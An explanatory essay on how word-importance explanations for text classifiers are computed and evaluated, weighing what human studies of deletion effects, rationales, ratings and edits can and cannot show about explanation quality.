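# Human studies as the test of explanation quality: what people can and cannot judge about word importance

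## What is a word-importance score, and why ask people to judge it?

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a piece of writing to a category, such as spam or not spam, or a favourable or unfavourable review. Many classifiers output a probability for each category, and the most probable category is the model's answer. These probabilities come from a long chain of arithmetic that a human reader can't interpret, so researchers have built explanation methods, which produce some account of why the model gave its answer. For text, this account is usually a set of marked words.

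Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, gives a typical case. A film review opens by calling Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive, then warns that the film is a disappointment. A neural network classified this negative review as positive. The explanation method identified "funniest" and "hilarious" as words supporting that classification, and "disappointment" as one of the strongest words against it. A reader can guess that the model counted praise for the actor as praise for the film.

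The marking is based on a number for each word, called its word-importance score, which is meant to measure how much the word contributed to the model's output on that one text. A positive score means the word pushed the model towards its answer, and a negative score means the word pushed it away.

The simplest such number is the deletion effect. Write p(y|x) for the probability the model gives its answer y on the full text x. Remove one word w, run the model again, and subtract:

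deletion effect of w = p(y|x) − p(y|x without w)

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a review, and 0.72 after "hilarious" is removed. The deletion effect of "hilarious" is the drop, 0.18. If removing "disappointment" instead raises the probability to 0.94, its deletion effect is −0.04.

### Where the scores come from

Deleting words one at a time is itself an explanation method, but Nguyen points out that it estimates each word's contribution independently of the others. Three other methods are also common.

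*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the text with words removed at random and records the model's probability for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those probabilities, counting copies close to the original more heavily. A word's weight in the sum is its score.

Gradient saliency uses calculus instead of deleting words. It measures how fast the output changes when the model's internal representation of a word changes by a tiny amount. That representation is a list of numbers, so the result is also a list, and someone has to choose how to reduce it to one score. Marasović's *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability* lists several ways, such as adding up the entries. It also notes that a tiny change to a word need not mean anything; for example, there is no word very slightly different from "hilarious".

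Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies them to models. To score a word, the method measures how much adding it to each possible subset of the other words changes the model's output, then averages these changes with fixed weights. The scores, plus a baseline for the case where no words are known, add up exactly to the model's output.

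These procedures can give different numbers even when each works perfectly. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, mention a model that needs only one of two features. Suppose such a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if a review contains "hilarious", "funniest" or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.9, so each has a deletion effect of zero. Yet each has a Shapley value of 0.4. Adding one of the words raises the probability by 0.8 if the other is absent and by nothing if it is present, and the average is 0.4. The two scores measure different things, and a reader who sees only a coloured word cannot tell which score the colour represents.

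On real models the differences are large. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested six methods, including LIME and a Shapley approximation, on a neural network that sorts news sentences by topic. Krishna and colleagues compared the eleven words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words appeared in both lists at the same rank. That is a strict criterion, and some pairs agreed much more when rank did not count. Two gradient methods, for example, then shared about 61% of their top words. Still, 21 of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had often met such disagreements in their own work. In a separate exercise with conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses showed that practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what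 to do.

Scoring methods also disagree on more recent language models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports ranking the same explanations with LIME and with a gradient method on 10,880 question-answering examples. The two methods agreed on the top explanation only about a fifth of the time.

### Why there is no answer key

For most models, there are no correct scores to check against, so we cannot identify and discard bad methods that way. Zhou and colleagues give two reasons: researchers have not agreed on what "attribution" means, and on ordinary data nobody knows in advance which features a model has learned to rely on, which is what the explanation is meant to reveal.

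One exception is logistic regression, a simple model that adds up one weight per word. Each word's contribution is known, so Nguyen used it as a reference. Researchers can also build a case with a known answer. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of birds, assigned the labels at random, and then altered every picture in one class, for instance with a watermark. A model that still classifies almost perfectly must be using the alteration, so nearly all of the importance should fall on the altered area. With the altered area covering 40% of the image, the best of the five methods they tried, a Shapley approximation, put 69% of the importance there on average. LIME put 49% there. The test used pictures rather than text, but the result is a reason not to assume that a well-known method is accurate where nobody can check it.

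Without an answer key, researchers test explanations by removing words and observing how the model's output changes. These tests can also conflict. Two accepted measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. An explanation scores well on comprehensiveness if deleting the marked words lowers the model's probability a lot, and well on sufficiency if keeping only those words lowers it little. Suppose only "hilarious" is marked in the review with two interchangeable words. The probability stays at 0.9 if that word alone is kept, which is a perfect result for sufficiency. It also stays at 0.9 if that word is deleted, which is the worst possible result for comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, consider these two measures and a third, and prove that any two of the three can rank the same pair of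 explanations in opposite order, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation is judged better.

Even how the words are removed matters. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models by keeping an explanation's top words and comparing the result with equally large random selections. For one model, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the explanation beat 86.4% of the random selections when they deleted the remaining words. It beat only 42.6%, which is worse than chance, when they replaced those words with words from other texts. That gap was the extreme case. Changing the procedure moved the explanation across their threshold for positive evidence in five of the 28 combinations of model and task.

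### True, convincing or useful

All of these tests concern faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

An explanation can look absurd and still be right. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separates newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was correct on 94% of held-out texts, but the words LIME marked as important included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the model could easily have learned to rely on it. A person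 who graded the explanation by how sensible it looked would have rejected it, even though it revealed a real fault in the model. Appearance alone is not enough to judge an explanation, because a strange one may mean that either the model or the explanation method is wrong, as Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) note in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*.

The reverse case is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation for it, and assumes the explanation shows the model's actual reasoning. If it doesn't, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

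Usefulness is also a separate matter, because highlights can help users without describing anything the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, and so make better decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg would keep people out of faithfulness testing. They argue that anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation. Their argument is persuasive for faithfulness. People cannot tell from reading a sentence how deleting a word would change the model's output, and human rationales, the words a person marks as the reason for the correct label, record the person's reasons rather than the model's. But the argument does not apply to usefulness, which has to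 be tested with people because deleting words cannot show whether an explanation helps someone.

### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed the framework for such testing in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that much of the field assumed that people know a good explanation when they see one, and they sorted other ways of evaluating explanations by how close they come to real use.

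At the most demanding level, real users do a real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors should use it to do so, and the measure is whether they catch more errors or discover new facts. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. These tests are slow, and experts' time is expensive.

At a cheaper level of evaluation, the participants are still people, but the task is simplified so that laypeople can do it. Participants might see two explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, they see a text and its explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also know the original output. Doshi-Velez and Kim have them say what would have to change in the text for the model to give a different output. In a common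 variant, they see an edited text and predict the new output. Success at these predictions is called simulatability.

The last level replaces people with a formula, such as the number of words an explanation marks or the fall in probability when those words are removed. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept these proxies mainly where human experiments have already validated that kind of explanation, but also where a method is too immature to test on people or an experiment would be unethical.

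Nauta and colleagues collect the objections that human studies are hard to replicate, often depend on poorly paid online workers, and favour simple explanations that match what participants already expect over explanations closer to what the network does. The last objection is the most serious. It applies most to tests in which people choose the explanation they prefer, since those measure plausibility almost by design. It applies less to simulation, in which participants predict the model's output, because each prediction can be checked against the actual output, whereas individual word scores have no known correct answers to check against.

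### How often researchers test on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms suggesting human evaluation in their titles or abstracts. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested an explanation on people.

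The figure is best taken as a lower bound. The search required a word like "user" or "human" just before one like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". Because the list did not include "study", the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study" but used none of the listed phrases. It would also have missed any paper that mentioned its participants only in the body. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

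Counts based on the papers' contents are higher. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found that 22% included a user study, while 33% offered only hand-picked examples. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, which amounts to about one method paper in twenty. For *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in 11% of the papers and claims to have tested faithfulness in 56%. The researchers checked a small sample of its answers and agreed with 88%. For papers at the main machine-learning conferences, a tenth to a fifth is therefore a fairer estimate than "below 1%". Most testing is done at the level that involves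 no people, often without the human validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to come first.

Some human studies test little. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they considered the output explainable, yes or no. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty in their work.

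## Can a person say how much deleting one word would change a model's output?

A person can't say precisely how much deleting one word would change a model's output. Someone who reads a film review and learns that a classifier called it positive with a probability of 0.95 can often guess which words helped. But deleting one of those words might change the probability by 0.07, by 0.24 or not at all, and the review doesn't contain enough information to work out which. The difficulty comes partly from how classifiers compute their answers and partly from how people judge quantities, which would be an obstacle even with a very simple classifier.

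### The same word can have a large or a small effect

Logistic regression is the easiest case, because it just adds up one fixed weight per word, plus a constant. The total is the log-odds of the answer, meaning the natural logarithm of the answer's probability divided by the probability of the alternative. This formula turns a total z back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose "enjoyable" has a weight of 1.0, and a review containing it has log-odds of 3 for "positive", which is a probability of 0.953. Deleting "enjoyable" lowers the log-odds to 2 and the probability to 0.881, so the deletion effect is about 0.07. In a more mixed review with log-odds of 0.5, the same deletion lowers the probability from 0.622 to 0.378. This effect is about 0.24, more than three times as large, and the model's answer changes from positive to negative. In a strongly positive review with log-odds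 of 6, the effect would be 0.004.

Each of these deletions divides the odds by about 2.7, but the probabilities change by different amounts because the curve is steep around 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1. To state the effect of a deletion, a person therefore has to know both the word's weight and the total for the rest of the text. A person asked for the change in log-odds instead would need to know only the weight, since that change is 1.0 for each of these deletions, but this holds only for models that add up one weight per word.

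A reader can't work out the weight from the review and the model's answer either, because models with different weights can give the same answer. A second model, trained on different data, might give "enjoyable" a weight of 0.2 and other words in the first review slightly more, so that the total is still 3. Both models then call the review positive with a probability of 0.953, but deleting "enjoyable" lowers the first model's probability by 0.07 and the second's by 0.01.

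In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) scored the words in film-review sentences by deletion, replaced the final layer of the classifier with random values, and scored the same words again. On average, a word's score changed sign 71% of the time. This is an extreme case, because a network with a random final layer no longer works as a classifier, and two properly trained models would presumably agree much more often. But the sentences were identical in both rounds, so a reader could not have predicted from them alone which scores to expect.

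### Words overlap

A person who knew how much two words mattered together still could not work out the effect of deleting either one alone. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if a review contains "great", "superb" or both, and 0.50 if it contains neither. In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.95, while deleting both lowers it by 0.45. Each word's Shapley value is half of that drop, 0.225.

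Now suppose the model requires both words, so that the probability is 0.95 with the pair and 0.50 with one or none. Deleting the pair still lowers the probability by 0.45, and the Shapley values are still 0.225 each, but the effect of deleting either word alone is now 0.45 instead of zero. A sensible reader might split the credit equally and answer "about 0.2 each", which is close to the Shapley values but wrong about the single-word deletion effects in both models.

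Ordinary sentences contain a lot of overlapping information. Pham and colleagues showed this by hiding single words and having BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words, predict them from the rest of the text. BERT predicted the exact word about 49% of the time in film-review sentences, 60% in pairs of short sentences and 65% in longer reading passages. When words are this predictable, a classifier may lose little information if one is deleted. How much it loses depends on whether it has learned to use the surrounding words, which a reader cannot see.

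### Most single deletions barely matter

Pham and colleagues also measured how often classifiers were right when one token (a word or part of a word) was deleted from the input. They used three tasks: judging the sentiment of film-review sentences, deciding how two sentences relate, and choosing answers to questions about a passage.

| Task | Accuracy on full texts | Fall after deleting one token | Fall after deleting many tokens, as LIME does |
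|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 87.83% | 3.52 points | 16.38 points |
| Relation between two sentences | 90.92% | 4.92 points | 25.74 points |
| Questions about a passage | 69.10% | 1.10 points | 17.85 points |

LIME removes about half of a text on average, so the last column shows that these classifiers do depend on the words, though they seldom depend on any single one. The passages in the third task are about 299 tokens long, which helps explain why removing one token made so little difference there.

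These figures measure changes in accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of how much a deletion changes the model's probabilities. A probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the answer. Some deletions also turn a wrong answer into a right one, which partly offsets the deletions that do the reverse. The figures therefore show that a single deletion rarely makes a right answer wrong, but not that most deletions have almost no effect on the probability.

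If most effects are small, they would be awkward to use in a test of people. Imagine a 20-word sentence in which one word has a deletion effect of 0.30 and the other nineteen have effects of 0.01. A participant who answers "zero" for every word is off by only about 0.02 on average, without knowing anything about the model or identifying the important word. Someone who recognises the important word but guesses 0.10 for each of the others gets a much worse score.

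Readers may also misjudge a deletion because they mentally restore the missing word. In one of the film reviews, the critic calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. Deleting "stone" breaks the phrase, but most readers will know what belongs in the gap. BERT gave "stone" a probability of 0.976. A reader who fills the gap is judging the original sentence instead of the broken one that the classifier processes.

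A similar problem affects Input Marginalization, the explanation method that Pham and colleagues mainly criticized. It replaces a word with BERT's suggestions, rather than deleting it, and averages the classifier's outputs over them. In a sentence about people preparing hot air balloons, BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997 as the first word of "hot air balloons". The method therefore compared the sentence almost entirely with itself, and it gave "hot" a score near zero regardless of how the classifier used the word. A reader who fills in the deleted word would make the same mistake. How often people do this is still a guess, because Pham and colleagues tested software and not readers.

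### People compare better than they measure

Even a person who could reliably sense how strongly each word affects a model would have to turn that sense into a number, and psychologists have long known that people are poor at this.

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments on absolute judgement, in which a person assigns a number to one thing at a time with nothing to compare it to. In an experiment by Pollack, listeners identified tones by number and heard the correct answer after each attempt. They never confused two or three tones, but with five or more they made frequent mistakes. However many tones Pollack used, listeners could sort them reliably into only about six classes. The figure was about five for loudness and four for saltiness. Across all the simple qualities Miller considered, the average was about 6.5 classes and the range was 3 to 15.

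Hake and Garner asked observers to judge the position of a pointer between two marks. Observers who could answer with any number from 0 to 100 conveyed about as much information as those who could choose only from the positions in use. A participant who reports a deletion effect as 0.17 may likewise be making a judgement much coarser than two decimal places.

Some people exceed these limits, such as musicians with absolute pitch, who can identify 50 or 60 notes. But Miller's participants could hear or see what they were judging, whereas nobody can perceive the effect of deleting a word. The participants also had an agreed set of labels and, in Pollack's experiment, constant feedback. A reader who has to put a number on the effect of deleting "superb" normally has neither, so Miller's limits are probably optimistic for this task.

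People seem to have difficulty reporting how much a word affected their own reactions, and even an accurate report would not measure the word's effect on the model. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Subjects sometimes did not know that a stimulus had influenced their response.

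Some researchers dispute that conclusion. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data. But the disagreement is mostly about whether people can describe how they think, and giving a numeric weight for each piece of evidence is much harder.

Researchers can test such weights by asking people how much weight they give each cue when making a judgement, then checking how well those weights reproduce their actual judgements. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* compared stated weights with weights estimated statistically from the judgements, using regression. The regression weights reproduced the judgements more accurately, partly because they were fitted to those same judgements, so poor self-knowledge does not explain the whole gap. For people whose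 stated policy amounted to a simple weighted sum, the two sets of weights led to very similar predictions. People seem to have some insight into their own weights, but not enough to replace measuring them.

People also combine evidence differently from a logistic model. When Birnbaum (1976) studied people's intuitive predictions from numerical cues, the effect of one cue shrank as more cues became available. This is consistent with people averaging the cues, but not with adding them. In a logistic model, a word with a weight of 1.0 adds 1.0 to the log-odds however long the review is. Someone who imitates such a model by intuition may therefore underestimate a word's effect in a long text, even if they judge the word itself correctly.

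The best evidence on how to ask about words comes from sentiment research. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had workers judge 3,207 English words and short phrases in two ways. On a rating scale, workers scored each term from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). In best-worst scaling, workers saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's best-worst score was the percentage of times workers chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative.

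As a consistency check, workers rated 180 terms twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart. In 37% of cases, the same worker gave the same term a different rating the second time, with an average difference of 1.27 points. The longer the interval, the more often the ratings changed.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad then randomly split the answers for each method into two halves, ranked the terms using each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. With all the answers, best-worst scaling reached 0.98 and the rating scale 0.95. Averaging many ratings evidently removes most of the noise, although best-worst scaling needed only 30% of the answers to reach 0.95.

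The gap was much wider for phrases in which one word reverses another. For 83 positive phrases with a negating word, such as "nothing wrong", agreement was 0.79 when people compared phrases using best-worst scaling, but only 0.17 when they rated each one on a scale. These phrases are the most relevant to deletion, because removing one word can change their meaning completely.

Neither method measures the effect of deleting a word. Best-worst scores describe what words mean to people and cannot be converted into a model's probability. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) comes a little closer, since it uses such scores to study how words like "never", "might" and "very" change the sentiment of a phrase. But the effect is on human readers, who only chose the most and least positive of four items and did not have to state its size. People who look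 at coloured words on a screen seem to make a similar relative judgement, comparing each shade with its neighbours.

### Reproducing a model's numbers

Apartment prices offer a fairer chance to see what people can do, because a simple model can show its whole calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to guess what price a model would predict for apartments in New York. One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

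price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model predicts a price of $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet. Removing a bathroom lowers the prediction by $350,000, whatever the apartment's other features. The screen therefore shows the equivalent of a deletion effect, which someone reading a review never sees.

The other version used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Half of the participants with each version saw the formula, and the other half saw only the predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of them in a comparison group with no model. The others studied ten apartments with the model's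 predictions and the actual prices, then guessed the model's predictions for twelve new ones.

People made the smallest errors when they saw the two-feature formula and the largest when they saw the eight-feature formula, which led to larger errors than seeing no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned that last comparison in advance, but a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same results. They suggest that the longer formula gave people too much information.

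This is discouraging for word-importance scores. The film-review sentences in the deletion experiments averaged about 20 tokens, more than twice the number of features in the version people found hardest, and a neural network has no short formula to show them. But the two-feature result shows that people can learn a model's numbers when there are very few of them. In a pilot study, participants who had seen the two-feature formula gave estimates of new prices that were closer to the model's predictions, before seeing those predictions.

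Participants who could not see the two-feature model's formula also guessed too low when predicting its price for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not adjust for the odd combination. Participants apparently assumed that it would, as they would have. Someone asked about a text classifier could easily make the same assumption and report how much a word ought to matter.

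Guessing the model's output successfully did not make people better at their actual task, estimating what each apartment had sold for. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version, although following it would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's price, which was too high, than people who could not.

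That last effect disappeared in a third experiment, where 999 people gave their own estimates of every price before they saw the model. It returned in a fourth experiment, with 800 people, but disappeared again when a message pointed out the unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the details of a formula can distract people from the case they are judging.

The number of features may matter less when people don't have to give a numerical answer. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether people could tell which of two models was more accurate, and found no evidence that the number of features affected their success. The task also differs in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

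### The nearest thing to a direct test

*Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (Buckmann and Hill, 2024) compared human scores for words with the effects of deleting them. Buckmann and Hill built a classifier of financial news by applying logistic regression to the numbers that a language model computes for a sentence. The two researchers independently marked how positive or negative the words and phrases were in 30 sentences, half positive and half negative. They then deleted each word separately and measured how far the sentence moved relative to the boundary between the two classes.

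The rank correlation between the first annotator's scores and the model's was 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Buckmann and Hill attribute part of the mismatch to the broken grammar left by deletion. When they removed whole grammatical units instead of single words, the correlation rose to 0.66. They call these phrase-level results difficult to interpret because some shortened sentences no longer made sense or were no longer about the original topic.

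Two people and 30 sentences are very little evidence, and the annotators weren't typical readers because they had built the classifier. They were also recording their own view of the words, not predicting the model's behaviour. In some of the disagreements, the classifier's judgement may have been better. It treated "compared" as a negative word in one sentence where the annotators had given it no importance, and Buckmann and Hill thought the model's reading was the better one.

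The comparison also didn't test the hardest part of the question, which is how large the change would be. Buckmann and Hill rescaled the model's effects to have the same spread in every sentence before comparing the scores, and their rank correlation used only the order of the scores. An annotator could have got a perfect result without knowing whether deleting a word would change the probability by 0.01 or 0.30.

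None of these experiments asked people to estimate a deletion effect and then checked the estimate against the model, so the claim that people can't do it precisely rests on argument and indirect evidence. The argument is strong for a reader who sees only the text and the model's answer, because models with very different deletion effects can give the same answer. It is weaker for someone who has spent a long time with one simple model, as the two-feature apartment formula shows. Experiments on edited texts, where people often guess poorly, usually ask for the model's new answer, not the size of the change.

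If the model's output for the full text is already known, running the model once more without the word gives the exact effect of deleting it, so researchers don't need people to estimate it. Measuring the effect for every word in a 20-word sentence takes 20 more runs. Even a person who was good at the task would be slower and less accurate. Human participants are more useful for studying questions that more runs of the model can't answer, such as whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next or notice that it has made a mistake.

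## What can people judge about words, and does it show whether an explanation is right?

People who can't put a number on the effect of deleting a word can still mark the words that support a label, say whether a word counts for or against it, compare words with each other, and edit a text so that a different label becomes correct. Researchers often use such judgements to score explanation methods, assuming that a good method will pick the words people picked. That assumption fails if people disagree about which words matter, or if the model relies on different words from the ones people use.

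### Marking the words that support a label

In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020) had online workers read 5,000 Yelp reviews, decide whether each was positive or negative, and highlight the words that indicated the sentiment. Three workers annotated each review. They had to read the whole review before highlighting, because doing so had raised agreement from 69% to 73% in a pilot with eight people. The workers judged the sentiment correctly about 95% of the time.

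The workers agreed less about the words. Sen and colleagues scored the overlap between two people's highlights on a scale where 0.5 means no similarity and 1 means a perfect match. Pairs of workers scored 0.73 to 0.75 on 50-word reviews and 0.69 to 0.71 on 200-word reviews. For example, two workers who mark 10 and 12 words in a 50-word review score about 0.73 if they have roughly 6 in common. On average, about 22 of the 50 words were marked by at least one worker, but only 5 were marked by all three.

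Some of this disagreement arises because some people highlight single words and others whole sentences. People also interpret the same text differently. One review complained about the chicken but told readers who wanted a quick meal to "go for it". A worker who called the review positive marked "go for it", while one who called it negative marked the advice to look elsewhere.

Even specialists often don't agree on a single important word. El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, had ten data scientists mark words in 1,973 sentences from film reviews, with more than one person working on each sentence. In 934 sentences, the labellers had no marked word in common. That total includes 82 sentences that depend on outside knowledge, in which nobody was expected to find a supporting word. Even without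 those, the labellers shared no word in 45% of the remaining sentences.

Agreement also varies with the task. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked three people to mark the words in Wikipedia extracts that supported or contradicted a claim about climate change. Their agreement averaged 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Brandl and Eberle also used an existing collection of news articles about forced labour, on which two annotators had agreed much more closely. The text that both had marked was 73% of the text that either had marked.

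Published figures can overstate how much annotators agree. *ERASER* (2019), a widely used collection of human rationales, compares each annotator of its film reviews with the majority vote of the two or three people who marked the same text. Each annotator's own vote counts towards that majority, so the figure will usually be higher than the agreement between two individuals.

### The instructions change the marks

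Because "important" is vague, people mark different words depending on how a researcher explains it. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, gave workers the same 100 film-review sentences and 100 commonsense questions with seven sets of instructions. Four were vague and asked for the words or parts that "support" the answer or are "critical" for predicting it. Two added examples that showed either a few key words or longer phrases. The last was precise and told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the answer.

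Workers given the precise test marked 21% of the words in the film reviews. Those given vague instructions marked 29% to 38%, and those shown examples of long phrases marked 45%. The precise test also produced the best agreement between workers on the reviews, though not on the commonsense questions. Examples did not improve agreement, which surprised Chiang and Lee.

The choice of instructions also affected which explanation method looked best, even though the model and the explanations stayed the same. Chiang and Lee compared each method's top words with the human marks, using Cohen's kappa with the closest of three annotators. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real text, scored 0.47 against marks made with the precise test, the highest of the five methods. Against marks made after annotators saw examples of long phrases, it scored 0.34,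 behind two other gradient methods that both scored 0.41.

A method that hides each word and measures the change in the model's output scored only 0.34 against the workers' marks from the precise test, even though that test asks people to imagine the same operation. The workers were judging their own confidence rather than the model's.

Some workers also annotate carelessly. Among workers with approval rates above 80% on earlier jobs, about 17% of the annotations for the commonsense questions marked no word at all, although workers were told that such answers would be rejected. For workers above 95%, the figure was 1.7%, but some still marked only the first word or a random selection. Chiang and Lee eventually chose their workers by hand, and rationale datasets collected without similar screening may contain a lot of noise.

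### Direction, comparison and small edits

People are fairly consistent in judging whether a word is positive or negative. In the 50-word reviews that Sen and colleagues studied, workers marked only about 6 negative words for every 100 positive ones in positive reviews, and about 20 positive words for every 100 negative ones in negative reviews. Some of those exceptions probably come from phrases such as "not good", in which a positive word helps make a negative point. People also disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether "I come here often" is praise or a neutral fact.

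Comparisons can be very reliable if there are enough of them, as in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's best-worst scaling. However, two people would agree with each other less than two large sets of answers do.

People are also good at editing a text so that its correct label changes. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each of 2,500 reviews. Kaushik and colleagues inspected every result and rejected only about 2%, because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam.

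The edits varied a great deal. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to 8 stars, and another turned a fantastic hidden world into one that was "supposed to be fantastic". For each review, Kaushik and colleagues divided the number of positions that both workers had changed by the number that at least one had changed. This overlap averaged 25.5% across all reviews, 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest ones. Nearly all of the edits worked, and there are many ways to make a positive review negative, so the low overlap is not a sign of poor judgement.

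The edits worked on human readers, but a neural network trained on the original reviews classified only 55.7% of the edited test reviews correctly, compared with 79.3% of the originals. Guessing would get about half right. BERT was less affected. The workers knew what makes a review positive, but the weaker network had evidently learned something else, such as which film genres tend to get good reviews.

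### Why people can rate importance to meaning

*A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2018) seems to show that people can give words precise numeric scores. Its goal was to improve automatic captions for people who are deaf or hard of hearing, since some caption errors matter more than others. Two annotators scored the words in telephone conversations from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05, according to how much harder the speaker's message would be to understand without each word. Words scored below 0.3 could be left out with little consequence, while losing a word scored 0.6 or more would change the message significantly.

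On about 3,100 tokens that both annotators scored, their concordance was 0.89. This measure is stricter than an ordinary correlation, because it also penalizes differences in the level and spread of the scores. If r is the ordinary correlation, m₁ and m₂ are the two annotators' average scores, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, then:

concordance = 2 · r · s₁ · s₂ / ((m₁ − m₂)² + s₁² + s₂²)

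Suppose one annotator always gives a score 0.2 higher than the other, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the concordance is only 0.82. A result of 0.89 therefore means the two annotators gave similar scores, not just a similar order.

This doesn't contradict the evidence that people can't state deletion effects. Kafle and Huenerfauth asked how important a word was to a reader, and the annotators were readers. They could imagine the text without the word and notice what they no longer understood. Nobody can do this for a classifier, which may ignore a word that is essential to the meaning or depend on one that isn't. The annotators also shared a guide to what the numbers meant, and the 0.89 measures their agreement with each other, not with any measured quantity.

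Kafle and Huenerfauth trained a neural network to predict the scores from the text. Its predictions reached a concordance of 0.84 with the human scores, although they were less accurate for words of middling importance. A word's importance to meaning depends largely on the text and the language, while the effect of deleting it also depends on the model.

### Human rationales as an answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that using human rationales as the correct answers when testing explanation methods measures plausibility instead of faithfulness, because a human rationale reflects what the model ought to do. They point out that a method should be able to explain a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. If a model calls a negative review positive, the words that make the review negative can't be the reason.

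Researchers often avoid this difficulty by leaving out the model's wrong answers. Brandl and Eberle, for example, compared rationales only where the model had answered correctly. But a model can also be right for a strange reason. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives the example of a newsgroup post about electronics by someone called Kolstad. The surname appears 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a classifier probably learns to treat it as a sign of electronics. An explanation method marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not.

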